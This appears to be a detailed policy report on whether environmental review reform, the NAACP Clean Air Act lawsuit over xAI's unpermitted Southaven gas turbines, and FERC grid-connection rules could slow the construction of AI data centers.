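Reviews take so long partly because officials fear losing in court. An official who expects a judge to look for omissions will study everything, and a presidential order to hurry does little to reduce that legal risk. After *Seven County*, the official can write a shorter review and expect it to survive a court challenge. For example, an agency that approves a gas pipeline can probably leave out pollution from the data center the pipeline will supply, if someone else is building the data center.

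The ruling also applies to every federal agency, and a later president cannot revoke it the way Trump revoked Biden's order on federal land. It could still help an administration that wants more careful reviews, since judges would have to defer to that administration's agencies too. It gives little protection to an agency that skips a required review altogether.

### What Congress changed in December 2026

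The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would have limited which projects need a NEPA review, given opponents 150 days to sue and restricted the relief judges could grant them. In the Senate, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), on September 30, 2026.

The Senate passed the permitting bill 62–33 on November 19 (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The House passed it 249–176 on December 1 (Groetzinger, 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*). Trump signed it two days later.

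The law makes several changes that affect data centers:

- **Time to sue.** Opponents of energy projects get 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The usual limit for NEPA claims had been six years.
- **Court orders.** A judge can no longer halt a project because its review violated NEPA, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026).
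- **Existing permits.** The law protects permits that agencies have already issued, as Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, reported.
- **Water.** It also limits the scope and length of reviews under the Clean Water Act.

The change to court orders is the most serious of these for anyone hoping to stop a data center. Environmental groups have used NEPA to block or pause projects on public land, including a highway in southern Utah. Under the new law, the agency must still do a review, but construction continues even if a judge finds that review inadequate. This is formally fast-tracking because the review requirement remains, but for neighbors it comes close to an override.

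Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, analyzed its October text, which senators later amended. In that version, a judge could only send a flawed review back to the agency, and the permit would stay in force while officials corrected the review. Opponents could sue only over issues they had raised themselves in public comments. If an agency missed its deadlines, its head could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on business until the work was done. Bookbinder doubted that the penalties on officials were constitutionally enforceable.

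Even Bookbinder thought some of these changes would matter less than they seemed. Groups that follow a review closely can decide whether to sue within 150 days. Judges had also become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA errors, because the agency usually corrected the paperwork and approved the project again. The new law mostly removed opponents' chance to delay projects, which was often their goal.

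Protecting existing permits could have longer-lasting effects. Bookbinder argued that the October text would prevent the government from tightening a project's federal permits, whatever happened later. If the final law works that way, a future administration could not slow AI by tightening the permits that data centers already hold. Many Democrats wanted this protection to stop the Trump administration from canceling wind and solar projects. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that backed the bill, commissioned a legal analysis from the law firm Arnold & Porter to address concerns like Bookbinder's, which seventeen state attorneys general had also raised.

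The bill's supporters included oil companies, renewable energy developers, labor unions and some climate groups. Most of them wanted to build things other than data centers, but they could agree on the goal of cheaper electricity. National security had little to do with how the bill passed. Some Democrats had wanted to wait for the new Congress in January and write a better bill, but changing the law now requires Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

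### How many data centers need a federal review

BAAJA covers projects that need a federal permit or use federal land or money, as the Salt Lake Tribune explains. The share of data centers that meet these conditions is unclear, but a large data center on private land may need no federal approval.

The farmland campus, for example, could open without any NEPA review of its own, and it could probably have done so before Trump returned to office. The county decides its rezoning. Its gas turbines need an air permit, but Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA in 1974, and a state agency will probably issue the permit anyway. Its wetland may not be federally protected, because in 2023 the Supreme Court limited protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a river, lake or similar body of water. If the wetland is protected, the company can design around it or use the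 nationwide permit for up to half an acre.

Reviews are more likely in the West, where the federal government owns much of the land that power lines have to cross, and in places like the Tennessee Valley, where a federal agency runs the grid. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, companies have mostly built on private land.

The reforms probably matter more for the energy infrastructure that data centers depend on than for the data centers themselves. An interstate gas pipeline needs federal approval, a nuclear reactor needs a federal license, and a long transmission line may cross several federal properties. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) describes energy infrastructure as BAAJA's main focus. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) quotes a White House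 official who expected the law to release $1.5 trillion in energy investment. The official was promoting the bill the day before it was signed, but the emphasis on energy seems right.

*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that BAAJA makes supporting infrastructure easier to build but also contains provisions meant to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The article rejects both opponents' claim that the law is a gift to data centers and some supporters' claim that it would not help them at all.

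A shorter environmental review speeds up a project only if the review is what is delaying it. Suppose a company needs one year for zoning, two for a federal review and four to get its turbines, and works on all three at once. Its data center campus would open after four years even if the government halved the review. A transmission line might gain more, but if a line took ten years and its review accounted for two of them, cutting the review to one year would still leave nine.

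Some critics of BAAJA wanted it to address staff shortages at federal agencies, the Salt Lake Tribune reported. John Ruple, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the paper that the law "treats symptoms without understanding their cause". If an office has too few biologists, a short deadline may make the review worse without speeding up the permit, because someone still has to decide on the permit itself.

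### Whether hurried reviews invite lawsuits

Until December 2026, the main practical argument against rushing environmental reviews was that a thin review could lose more time than it saved. An agency might finish in a month, lose in court two years later and have to start again with the building half finished. The Interior Department's emergency procedures, which rest on the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025, looked especially vulnerable to legal challenge. They allow the department to review some energy and mining projects in under 28 days.

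*Seven County* had already weakened this argument, and BAAJA weakens it much further. A bad review no longer puts the project at risk, so officials have less reason to write a good one. Bookbinder expected agencies to do the minimum. Faster reviews also give neighbors less time to learn about a project and organize against it. Local opposition has stopped data centers that courts would have allowed.

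Lawsuits will probably continue under other laws, because the limit on court orders that the Salt Lake Tribune describes applies to violations of NEPA. The October text would still have let a judge temporarily halt a project for violating a different statute if opponents showed a "substantial likelihood" of winning. Opponents can challenge a data center's wetland permit under the Clean Water Act and its turbines under the Clean Air Act. These claims are often harder to bring because opponents must show that the company or the agency broke a substantive rule, not just that an environmental report was incomplete.

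## The Southaven lawsuit and the national-security argument in court

A company that burns gas to power a data center usually needs an air permit, and its neighbors can sue if it starts without one. The clearest test of that right is a lawsuit over the turbines xAI runs in Southaven, Mississippi. In June 2026 the Justice Department tried to end the suit, citing the U.S. military's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A federal judge refused in October. By then xAI had installed more than twice as many turbines as when the suit began, and some were still running.

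### How xAI came to run turbines without permits

xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, built its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the plant that powers it just across the state line. As at its first Memphis site, the company used portable gas turbines so that it would not have to wait for the grid.

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits, as Stan reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Regulators commonly make this allowance for small portable engines, such as a diesel generator at a building site, but xAI used it for a power plant. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, about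 as much as the farmland campus would need.

The NAACP estimated that these turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away. Most kinds of new plant need a federal preconstruction permit if they can emit 250 tons a year. A permit would have required xAI to install the best available pollution controls before it started the turbines, which takes time and money.

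### What a citizen suit allows

The Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision, section 7604 of Title 42, lets private parties sue a company that breaks an emission limit or builds a major source of pollution without a permit. For claims about emission limits, they must notify the company, the state and the EPA at least 60 days before suing. If the EPA or the state files its own case and pursues it diligently, the private parties cannot bring theirs. Otherwise, a judge can order the company to comply and impose fines, which go to the US Treasury.

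The NAACP and its Mississippi conference gave their warning on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). They asked Judge Debra Brown to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, and to impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, far less than the roughly $20 billion that xAI is investing in Mississippi. The governor cited the investment figure in a letter to the court, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reported. A judge could count many violations at once, but the shutdown was still the greatest threat to xAI.

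Each state writes a plan for meeting national air standards, and federal courts can enforce that plan once the EPA approves it. Mississippi's view that no permit was necessary therefore did not settle whether one was required. The NAACP argued that the state regulator had no authority to exempt sources that the Clean Air Act covers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026).

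On May 6 the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down while the case continues. The NAACP counted 33 turbines when it announced the request. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* reported that the NAACP, in a June 12 filing, put the number at 57 by mid-May, with two more planned.

### The Justice Department's argument

On June 15 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asked to join the case as a plaintiff, on the same side as the NAACP, and then end it permanently.

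The reasoning started from the Clean Air Act, which lets the federal government intervene in any citizen suit at any time. Someone who intervenes by right becomes a full party. Under the federal rules of procedure, a plaintiff may drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment, and xAI had done neither. The government could therefore join as a plaintiff and drop the whole case, whether or not the NAACP agreed.

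A plaintiff can normally drop only its own claims, so the department gave two reasons why it could drop the NAACP's as well. First, it argued that Congress had made the EPA and the states the main enforcers of the Act and had given citizens only a supporting role. It relied on *Gwaltney*, a 1987 case in which the Supreme Court warned against letting citizens seek penalties that the government had chosen to forgo. Second, it argued that the president's executive power under Article II includes deciding whether to punish a violation at all, so a private group that seeks fines for the Treasury over the president's objection would be using a power that belongs to the president.

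The Clean Air Act's text weakens the department's first argument. The Act lets the government block a citizen suit by suing the polluter itself and pursuing the case properly. The department wanted to block the suit without suing anyone. It pointed to the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government and lets the government dismiss their cases. But that law expressly grants the power to dismiss, which Congress left out of the Clean Air Act.

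The constitutional argument is more serious, because several judges have taken it up. In a 2024 Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil, eight judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven disagreed, partly because the government had supported that suit. However, the Supreme Court held in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that fines paid to the Treasury can help the people who sue by deterring future violations. The department acknowledged that Judge Brown had to follow *Laidlaw* and reserved the right to challenge it later.

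The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* calls the government's theory novel and potentially "a powerful new tool" for limiting citizen suits under other statutes. The Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act have similar provisions. If the theory succeeded, an administration could protect any polluter from citizen suits for any reason, even one unrelated to AI or defense.

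The department accepted that the theory does not prevent people from suing for compensation for their own losses. A group of Southaven residents filed such a case in June over turbine noise and its effect on their property values (Mississippi Free Press, 2026).

### What the Pentagon said about Grok

The department attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley wrote that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. During Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley warned that limits on energy or spare computing capacity would severely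 affect many of the Pentagon's tools.

xAI went further in October. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes its brief to the Fifth Circuit, according to which the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict".

This is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs these particular turbines. The passages the Justice Department quoted from Stanley do not identify the data center that runs the military's version of the model. That version might need only a small part of xAI's computing capacity, and xAI could perhaps give the Pentagon priority if power ran short. According to Stanley, two other models could do the same classified work.

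The NAACP wanted the turbines stopped only until xAI had permits and pollution controls, rather than Grok shut down permanently. The government therefore had to show that the military needed the power before xAI could get a permit, which is a much narrower claim than that the military needs Grok.

If courts accepted the broader claim, the developers of all four models Stanley counted, not just xAI, could say their power supply was a military matter. The claim could also cover the data centers that train new models, because Stanley was concerned about refining and upgrading Grok as well as running it.

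### Judge Brown's two rulings

The department's motion was technically flawed at first because the department filed it in the name of the United States, while the Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator. The department added the administrator, Lee Zeldin, in July, as Kanu and Wittenberg reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026).

On October 19 Brown let the administrator join the case but refused to let the government end it. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act, Lin reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The EPA's role as main enforcer did not give it complete control over every Clean Air Act case. Brown found that Congress had specified one way for the government to block a citizen suit, which was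 to diligently pursue its own case, and that the EPA had brought none against xAI, according to Moltzen in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

Brown considered the national-security reasons irrelevant to the motion. The department had told her that its reasons should not affect her decision, since it claimed a right to dismiss the case without judicial review. The ruling therefore leaves open how much Grok's military value would count under another legal theory.

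On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she rejected the company's arguments that the turbines were mobile sources, that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. On the last point, she reasoned that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

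The ruling on mobile sources matters most to other developers. Brown accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, Stan reported, but held that she did not have to follow it. Mississippi's plan incorporates federal rules, and she concluded that the plant does not count as a mobile source under them. Mississippi's assurance could still help xAI when Brown considers a fine, because following its regulator's advice makes a company look less blameworthy.

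Greenberg Traurig had predicted that a ruling for the plaintiffs would confirm that private parties can sometimes enforce the Act even after a state agency has signed off. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. But a developer who plans to put trailer-mounted turbines beside a data center must now consider the risk that neighbors will sue, even if the governor and the president support the project.

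Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. Her rulings let the NAACP try to prove it.

### The appeal and the new claim against the NAACP

In August, Brown said during a telephone conference that she intended to deny dismissal. The government then demanded a ruling by September 10 or a pause in the case, as Moltzen reported in *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (2026). On September 18, before Brown had issued a written decision, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit against what it called a "constructive denial", meaning that she had in effect denied dismissal by not ruling. Brown later held that the appeal was premature, and the Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case.

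Brown gave the government until October 23 to file a pleading if it wanted to take part. On that day the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP. It asked Brown to declare that the right to intervene includes a right to dismiss and that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". She had rejected the same argument four days earlier. The department probably wants a formal judgment it can appeal, since a party usually cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case is over.

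The Fifth Circuit may be more sympathetic to the government than Brown. The eight judges who expressed concern in the ExxonMobil case did so even though the government was on the citizens' side, and now it opposes them. But a majority of the full court would have to act on that concern by recognizing a power to dismiss that Congress did not enact. The Supreme Court could also take the case, and Justices Thomas and Alito have both questioned arrangements of this kind.

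A safer option for the government is to have the EPA sue xAI itself and agree to a settlement with a small fine and a timetable for permits. The Justice Department's brief cites a 1990 appeals court decision in which such a settlement ended claims that citizens had filed before the government sued. But the EPA would have to allege that xAI broke the law, which would contradict both Mississippi and the administration's public defense of the company. A judge would also have to approve the settlement.

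### Why the injunction is a harder question

Military need could still decide whether the turbines have to stop. A judge ruling on a preliminary injunction considers how likely the plaintiffs are to win, what harm they would suffer in the meantime, what harm an order would do to the other side, and the public interest, which includes national security.

The Supreme Court has twice given the national-security argument great weight. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without a Clean Water Act permit. The trial judge found this illegal and told the Navy to apply for a permit, but let the training continue. The Supreme Court held that the judge had the discretion to do that. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the justices lifted restrictions that lower courts had imposed on sonar exercises to protect whales, mainly because the Navy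 needed trained crews.

Brown could similarly find that xAI probably broke the law but let it run the turbines while it applies for permits. xAI's opponents would then win the legal argument, but the data center would stay at full power.

The Navy cases differ from this one. The Navy was the polluter, and its officers testified about its own training. xAI is a private company with hundreds of millions of other users, and it chose to install the turbines first. Brown could also order a partial shutdown that left enough power for military work, if the Pentagon showed how much it needed.

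xAI told the court that losing the plant's power abruptly would cause "catastrophic harms" and that Grok "would largely cease to function", in court papers that Webull quoted from a Memphis newspaper's report. The company made this argument to show how much damage an injunction would do. It also suggests how strong an indirect brake can be, because a judge enforcing an ordinary air permit rule could switch off most of a frontier AI service within days.

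Brown first scheduled the injunction hearing for August 24 and later moved it to October. It is unclear whether she held it. The injunction request was still pending on October 24, according to Moltzen, and Brown's October 30 ruling was on xAI's motion to dismiss. The government's intervention may have contributed to the delay, although its lawyers complained in September that Brown was determined not to let the intervention postpone the October hearing.

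### Whether the president could exempt the turbines

The Clean Air Act lets the president grant exemptions from some of its requirements for reasons of national interest. If one of these exemptions covered the turbines, the government would have had little need for its argument about citizen suits.

Section 112(i)(4) can apply to private companies. It lets the president exempt any stationary source from a standard for hazardous air pollutants for renewable periods of up to two years. To do so, the president must determine that the technology to meet the standard is not available and that the exemption is in the national-security interest.

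Trump has used this power widely. The plaintiffs in *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, a lawsuit over the exemptions for coal plants, pointed out that he had granted two-year exemptions to three other categories of industry, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the case. The court put the case on hold while the EPA reconsidered the underlying rules. The plaintiffs objected that the government could use new exemptions to "perpetually dodge review".

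Section 112(i)(4) would solve only part of xAI's problem, because it covers standards for toxic pollutants, such as the formaldehyde that gas turbines emit. The NAACP makes some claims of that kind, but most of its case concerns the permits a major source needs before construction, which come under other parts of the Act. Trump would also have to determine that the technology was unavailable, although manufacturers already sell catalysts that remove formaldehyde from turbine exhaust. And xAI would have to say the turbines were stationary, after telling Brown they were mobile.

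Section 118(b) covers more kinds of requirement, but only for pollution sources that belong to a federal department or agency. The president may exempt such a source for up to a year at a time if that is in the "paramount interest of the United States". The turbines belong to no federal department or agency, so their usefulness to the Pentagon isn't enough. They might qualify if the government bought or took over the plant. Even then, the president could not use section 118(b) to waive the Act's performance standards for new turbines, and could waive its toxic-pollutant standards only under the conditions of section 112(i)(4).

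There is also an emergency provision, section 110(f), that does cover private plants and state permit rules. If a governor asks and the president finds an energy emergency, the governor can suspend part of the state's air plan for up to four months. The governor must find high unemployment or a loss of energy for homes near the plant, and must show that the suspension would help. Governor Tate Reeves warned the court that shutting down the turbines would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy", but the Act requires an emergency that already exists.

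None of the three provisions covers a private power plant that lacks a preconstruction permit. Congress considered national security when it wrote the Act, and it limited the president's exemptions to toxic pollutants and the government's own facilities. This makes it harder to argue that the executive has a general power to excuse a defense contractor. Congress could create such a power, and the EPA can narrow the permit rules through the regulatory changes it has already begun.

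### Whether the turbines kept running

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | In court |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | No case yet |
| April 2026 | At least 27 | The NAACP sues |
| Early May | 33 | The NAACP asks for an injunction |
| Mid-May | 57 | Brown sets deadlines for June |
| Mid-July | 59 | The government's motion is pending |
| End of July | 69 | The government's motion is pending |
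| End of August | 69, with 11 powered down | Brown has said she will refuse dismissal |
| Late October | Some still running | The government and xAI lose their motions |

The NAACP supplied the April and May counts. The figure of 59 comes from regulators' emails described in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the end of July, the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026).

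Other evidence shows that xAI kept using the turbines, which these counts alone cannot show because a turbine on the site is not necessarily running. In February, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) included images of turbines operating without permits. In September, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reported that dozens of temporary turbines were powering the company's expansion. In late October, Lin reported the regulator's position that the temporary turbines were operating in compliance with state rules.

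xAI therefore kept at least some of the turbines running from before the lawsuit until late October 2026, through the government's defeat on October 19. They probably ran into December as well. The state had given some of them five months beyond the usual 12, because the permanent turbines were late, and that extension lasts until about the end of the year.

The only reduction on record came from the company, which announced at the end of August that it had powered down 11 turbines and would keep removing the rest (Bennett, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, 2026). The lawsuit may have encouraged this, but the first turbines were about to reach the state's 12-month limit, so the company would have needed a new arrangement anyway.

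The same state agency has issued air permits for the permanent turbines that will replace the temporary ones. Residents should get cleaner air per unit of power, which the NAACP could count as a success. The result is much less encouraging for anyone who hoped air permits would slow AI, because xAI got well over a year of electricity before it had to meet the ordinary rules, and it did not have to shut down Colossus 2 to meet them. Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven in late October, the week that Brown refused to dismiss the suit, as Harress reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (2026).

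## Federal rules for connecting data centers to the grid

Most developers wait for a grid connection instead of bringing in their own turbines as xAI did. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to shorten the wait with a national rule. FERC has not written one. It told the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend or change their rules, and they submitted their main proposals in November 2026.

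### How a large customer gets connected

A developer first asks the local utility for service. The utility, sometimes with the regional grid operator, studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load and which upgrades they would need. The developer then signs a contract and puts down money, and the utility orders transformers and starts building. State regulators set the terms of the retail service and usually have to approve new lines. In some regions the study alone takes about nine months, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. Construction can take years.

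Power plants have had standard federal procedures for connecting to the grid since 2003, but large customers such as data centers have none. A developer's wait therefore depends heavily on which utility serves the site.

The reason is the division of authority between FERC and the states, which dates from the Federal Power Act of 1935. In 1927 the Supreme Court had ruled that Rhode Island could not regulate the price of power that one of its utilities sold to a utility in Massachusetts. Congress filled the gap by putting interstate transmission and wholesale sales under federal regulators, and left the rest to the states.

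A large data center does not fit this division well. It buys retail electricity, as a house does, but it may connect to high-voltage lines that FERC regulates, and the upgrades it needs can raise transmission charges for customers in other states. The problem is worst in PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 gigawatts of that growth coming from data centers, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). One Ohio utility forecast that new load would nearly triple its current peak by 2032.

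### What the Energy Secretary proposed

Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the Energy Secretary propose rules to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a final decision, but FERC alone decides what to do with the proposals.

Wright used this power on October 23, 2025, and asked for final action by April 30, 2026. The proposal, which became FERC's docket RM26-4, covered loads above 20 megawatts. It contained 14 principles, and these mattered most to developers and states:

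- FERC would regulate large loads' connections to the interstate transmission system.
- Grid operators would study new loads together with new power plants and charge standard deposits.
- Customers who agreed to cut their use when the grid was short would get a faster study, perhaps within 60 days.
- Customers would pay the full cost of the upgrades they needed, possibly with credits later.
- A power plant that wanted to divert output from the grid to a new customer next door would face a reliability study.

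The remaining principles dealt with matters such as protective equipment, reliability standards and the treatment of requests already under review.

The claim of federal authority was the most contentious part, because FERC had historically left customer connections to the states. The Energy Department argued that connecting a large load directly to the transmission system is a critical part of transmission service, and that states would keep control of retail sales and power plant siting. State regulators opposed the claim. In practice, a factory or data center negotiates its connection and its retail service with the same utility, so a federal rule on connections could leave a state with much less influence over the whole deal.

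FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and missed Wright's deadline. On April 16, in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), it agreed that the problem was urgent and promised "quick, efficient, and legally durable" action by the end of June.

### Why FERC refused a similar request in 2018

Rick Perry, an earlier Energy Secretary under Trump, used section 403 before Wright did. In September 2017 he proposed that grid operators guarantee that power plants with 90 days of fuel on site recovered their costs, which in practice meant coal and nuclear plants. He argued that the grid needed these plants to withstand disruptions.

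In January 2018 FERC rejected the proposal 5–0, although Trump had appointed four of the five commissioners. Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can change a grid operator's rules only after finding that the existing ones are unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. The commissioners concluded that Perry had not shown this. They closed the case and opened a general inquiry into the grid's resilience.

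The same legal test applied to Wright's proposal, but the politics were different. Perry wanted customers to pay more to keep old plants open, and much of the energy industry objected. In 2026 FERC agreed with Wright that existing rules were failing, and disagreed with him mainly about how much of the problem the federal government should solve.

### New services for data centers next to power plants

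FERC was already working on co-location, in which developers build a data center beside a power plant and connect directly to it, while relying on the grid for backup or extra supply. In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have let an Amazon data center draw more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In February 2025 it opened a wider case on PJM's rules.

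FERC decided that case on December 18, 2025. Several parties argued that a data center's deal with a generator was a matter for the states. FERC answered that it has exclusive authority over how power plants connect to the interstate system, as JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains. It found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable and ordered three new transmission services:

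- **Interim non-firm service.** The data center connects before the grid upgrades are ready and accepts that PJM may cut it off. It moves to ordinary firm service automatically when the upgrades are complete.
- **Firm contract demand.** The data center reserves a fixed amount of grid power, for example a fifth of what it uses, and must never draw more.
- **Non-firm contract demand.** The data center draws grid power only when the lines have room and there is no emergency.

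Customers with non-firm contract demand pay no charge for generating capacity because PJM does not have to plan for that load, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Customers with either firm or non-firm contract demand need separate metering and equipment that stops them from drawing more power than they contracted for.

On June 18, 2026, FERC largely upheld this decision and settled many of the details, mostly in developers' favor. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that PJM had wanted to limit when customers could use non-firm service and set how much they had to reserve. FERC told PJM to let customers reserve any amount, including zero. PJM had also wanted to end a customer's service after one failure to cut its load when told to, but FERC raised the threshold to two failures.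 FERC also extended the new services to customers with their own generators behind the meter.

Some of the terms are unfavorable to developers. A data center that reserves firm contract demand cannot switch to non-firm for five years. One that takes more than it reserved pays a penalty at twice the firm rate. The data center must also pay for some grid-stability services based on its total demand, including the part its own generators supply.

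### How a flexible data center could connect early

Suppose the 500-megawatt farmland campus is in PJM's territory and has 400 megawatts of gas turbines on site. The buildings will be ready in June 2028, but the grid upgrades needed for full firm service will take until June 2032. Under the old rules, a campus that wanted full grid service would probably wait for the upgrades.

With interim non-firm service, the campus could connect in 2028. If PJM has room for all 500 megawatts except during 200 hours a year, mostly in heat waves and cold snaps, it would cut the campus off in those hours and the turbines would take over. The campus would then be 100 megawatts short for 200 hours, or 20,000 megawatt-hours a year. At full power it would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours, so it would lose less than half a percent of its computing energy and open four years earlier. Even without turbines, it would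 lose 2.3 percent.

These numbers are favorable to the developer. Non-firm service is worth much less if the local lines are full for half the year, and PJM is required to offer interim service only where it judges that it can do so reliably. The turbines also need an air permit, and manufacturers have long waiting lists. Still, the example shows why non-firm service may be the most important of FERC's changes for anyone hoping that the grid will slow AI. It lets the developer start before the upgrades are built, whereas with a faster study the developer only finds out sooner that it must wait.

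PJM proposed to begin offering the three services on June 1, 2029, because it first has to adapt its software and its capacity market, in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. With that start date, the farmland campus would gain three years instead of four. FERC called the issues urgent, urged PJM to consider an earlier date and told it to explain whether any of the services could start sooner.

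### The six orders of June 18

On the same day, FERC answered Wright's wider proposal with six show-cause orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates. A show-cause order tells a company that its rules appear unlawful and that it must either defend them or propose changes. FERC named five areas for reform:

- **Studies.** Grid operators need clear application rules, rising financial commitments to discourage speculative requests, and studies that take 60 to 90 days.
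- **Costs.** They should publish the cost of upgrades for large loads. The utility or other company that buys transmission for a data center should guarantee a minimum payment, even if the data center never opens.
- **Co-location.** They need rules for data centers that connect directly to power plants. The PJM order left this to the separate case.
- **Flexible loads.** They should consider offering the new PJM services to other customers who can cut their use.
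- **Nearby power plants.** They should give faster studies to generators that will serve a large load within about two substations.

The orders kept much of Wright's plan for speeding up connections but claimed less authority.

| | Energy Department's proposal | FERC's June 2026 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One national rule | Separate orders to six grid operators |
| Size of load | Above 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more, on lines above 69 kilovolts |
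| What FERC would control | The connection itself | How utilities and grid operators study transmission service for the load |
| Study time | Perhaps 60 days for flexible loads | 60 to 90 days |
| Upgrade costs | The load pays everything, possibly with later credits | Mostly shared among transmission customers, with a guaranteed payment from whoever serves the load |

A utility usually buys transmission service on a data center's behalf. FERC claimed exclusive authority over the study of that service because the cost of the upgrades identified in the study ends up in federal transmission rates. It said states would still decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may make them, and where the data center can be built. The data center might therefore get a faster study, but it gained no federal right to be served.

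The orders cover only six regions, which have nearly two-thirds of the load that pays FERC-regulated rates. Utilities elsewhere, including those in most of the Southeast, do not have to change anything yet, although FERC kept Wright's docket open and could still write a rule for them. Most of Texas has its own grid outside FERC's authority. On the day FERC issued the orders, Texas regulators approved a process for studying large loads in batches. Linklaters reports that applications for the second batch will probably not open until summer 2027.

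### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan in October

Faster connections are of limited use if there is not enough electricity. PJM's market monitor, an independent watchdog, asked FERC to rule that PJM should add large loads only when it has enough transmission and generating capacity to serve them. That would have made the power shortage a formal limit on data centers. According to a summary by New York's electric reliability council (NYSRC, 2026), FERC rejected the complaint as procedurally inadequate, for reasons "unrelated to the gravity of the issues".

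PJM then proposed two remedies, including a special auction to pay for new power plants. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states had jointly requested the auction in January 2026. In September, FERC approved only part of the auction plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

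Under PJM's other remedy, new data centers of 50 megawatts or more could either bring their own new generation or connect without it and accept being cut off first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reported that FERC found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. FERC kept two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).

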